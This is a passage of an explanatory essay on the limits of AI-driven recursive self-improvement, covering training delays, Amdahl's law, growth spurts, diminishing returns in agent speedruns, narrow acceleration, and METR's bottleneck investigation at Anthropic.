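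More efficient training could shorten the wait. If a company's methods became three times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model on the same chips in a third of the time. It could instead use the gain to train a more capable model, or split the gain between the two. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far companies could avoid the wait this way, or by repeatedly post-training one model.

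Research can also be hard to divide up. Suppose a team has to run 20 one-day experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Run one after another, they take 20 days no matter how many researchers the team has. If each experiment has two possible results, the team could save time by running every possible follow-up at once, but doing this for all 20 steps would take about a million experiments and far more chips.

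The Jones equation sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and an unlimited number would make it infinitely fast. Chan and colleagues reject the infinite result because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They cite a 2026 paper by the economist Philip Trammell, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, on whether such equations still hold for very large research workforces.

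A single AI system may also think faster than a person, which would shorten the time between experiments even when they have to run one after another. This helps most when the experiments are short. If a researcher needs a day to interpret a result and the next experiment takes an hour, faster thinking could save most of the time, but it would save very little if the next experiment takes a month.

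There is no direct evidence of how much these delays slow AI research. They seem more likely to limit how fast the loop can eventually go than to keep it from speeding up. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled even though the company still has to train its models, but the same delays could matter much more at ten times the old pace.

### Work that AI still does badly

AI agents do some parts of research far better than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but still do badly on complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Agents also have trouble with disappointing results, as in the two papers that the NeurIPS authors rejected.

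*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that after a company has automated 95% of a process, the other 5% can still limit how fast the process runs. That 5% might involve taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time. By Amdahl's law, if that work took 5% of the time before automation, the whole process could become at most 20 times as fast.

A twentyfold speed-up would still be larger than the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated. The need for human work is therefore a much stronger argument against unlimited acceleration than against making several years of progress in one. This assumes that AI can take over the other 95% of the work.

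Companies might also avoid some of this work instead of automating it. The essay compares this with the Indian pharmaceutical industry of the 1990s, which got round the limits of Western drug development by inventing much cheaper manufacturing methods. An AI company might similarly replace a slow expert judgement with thousands of quick tests. But the Indian industry needed years of trial, dealings with regulators and institutional changes, so workarounds can also be slow to develop.

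Inventing a new approach may be harder to automate than improving an existing one. The essay argues that current systems are especially good at exploiting existing ideas, particularly where feedback is fast and clear, but that they probably won't move smoothly on to creating new ideas and building them into how models learn. It predicts that they will contribute to such ideas in the coming decade, at first by working with researchers on problems that neither could solve alone.

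This distinction is hard to test. Researchers often recognise an important new idea only after others have built on it, and many successful ideas combine older ones. The loop might also not need a major new idea for some time if companies can still make large gains with existing methods. Chan and colleagues say data is missing on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

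Human review could also remain slow because people may want it to. A company that could let agents launch large training runs on their own might decide that the risk is too great. Amodei has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Better AI would not automatically remove such limits, since people might want more review as systems became more powerful.

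### Growth spurts

A loop can meet the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and then stop meeting them. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It happens, for example, when AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training whose costs add up, so that 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. Suppose both parts start with an efficiency of 2:

| Efficiency of the first part | Efficiency of the second part | Overall efficiency |
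|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.98 |

As overall efficiency approaches its limit of 2, the return on further work falls quickly. At the start, making the second part 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second part's efficiency has reached 20, another 1% adds only 0.09%. A loop that was easily strong enough to speed up by itself could lose more than four-fifths of its strength this way.

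If AI then also learned to improve the first part and raised its efficiency to 20, overall efficiency would jump from 1.82 to 10. Progress might therefore come in several spurts with slower periods between them. An outside observer who saw only part of this pattern could easily mistake the first spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion, or could wrongly conclude from the slow period after it that the loop had failed.

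A rapid increase in the compute used for one kind of training can also speed up progress temporarily. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If a company triples its total compute in a year and raises the share for reinforcement learning from 2% to 20%, reinforcement learning gets 30 times as much compute. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, so most further growth has to come from a larger total.

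That forecast could still prove right, since 2027 is still to come. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster in October 2026 than before October 2025, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared at Anthropic. The finding rests largely on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which differs from METR's time horizon. One company's pace also may not match the industry's.

Agents can also run out of improvements to find. In METR's speedrun tests, agents were like apple pickers who soon collected everything within reach. In 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty developed this comparison into a model of AI research. Suppose an agent can make a program at most 2% faster, and it finds half of the remaining improvement with each $1,000 spent. The first $1,000 makes the program 1% faster and the second adds 0.5%. After $4,000 the gain is almost 1.9%, and spending another $4,000 adds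 only about 0.1 percentage points.

In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis of the feedback loop, a company can afford more automated researchers when AI gets cheaper to run, and those researchers can look for ways to make it cheaper still. But if they all find the same easy improvements, this part of the loop has little effect, and the speedrun results suggest that it is weak at present. The loop can still continue, but it depends more on the quality of the researchers than on their number.

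A large company has thousands of programs, many of them less carefully tuned than the one in the speedrun, so its agents might take much longer to run out of easy improvements. Each new model architecture or type of chip would also create more easy improvements to find.

### Faster progress at only some things

Progress is more likely to come in spurts if AI gets better mainly at work that is easy to check. On PostTrainBench, agents trained models that beat the official versions at function calling but fell far behind them in creative writing. AI could similarly improve faster at the narrow capabilities that the loop needs than at the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs.

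The loop could keep speeding up inside an AI company while AI's usefulness elsewhere rose much more slowly. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency at first adds four points to a model's score in both research engineering and general office work. Later it still adds four points in engineering but only one in office work, because good examples of office work are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues find this kind of gap plausible, partly because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

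A narrow acceleration could also weaken the loop itself. Agents might keep raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new situations or judge which research is worthwhile. They would then get better at engineering without getting better at directing research. But a narrow system optimizing for a higher score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would improve many other abilities.

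Faster AI research would not remove delays in the rest of the world. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a scenario in which AI systems set out to cure Alzheimer's disease and hire one another to build data centres, mine metals and supply power. They could do a lot of business without waiting for human customers, but they would still need working treatments, physical equipment and legal approval. These delays would affect AI research mainly through the supply of chips, energy and money.

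### The search for bottlenecks at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on these limits comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The finding covers limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in it because its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

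METR's list of four limits also does not include human judgement, review or the length of training runs. Anthropic is buying more chips every year, so a lack of bottlenecks there does not show that the loop would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips. Even if METR found that experiment compute was sufficient for the coming year, Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments version could still be right about what would happen if the company stopped buying chips.
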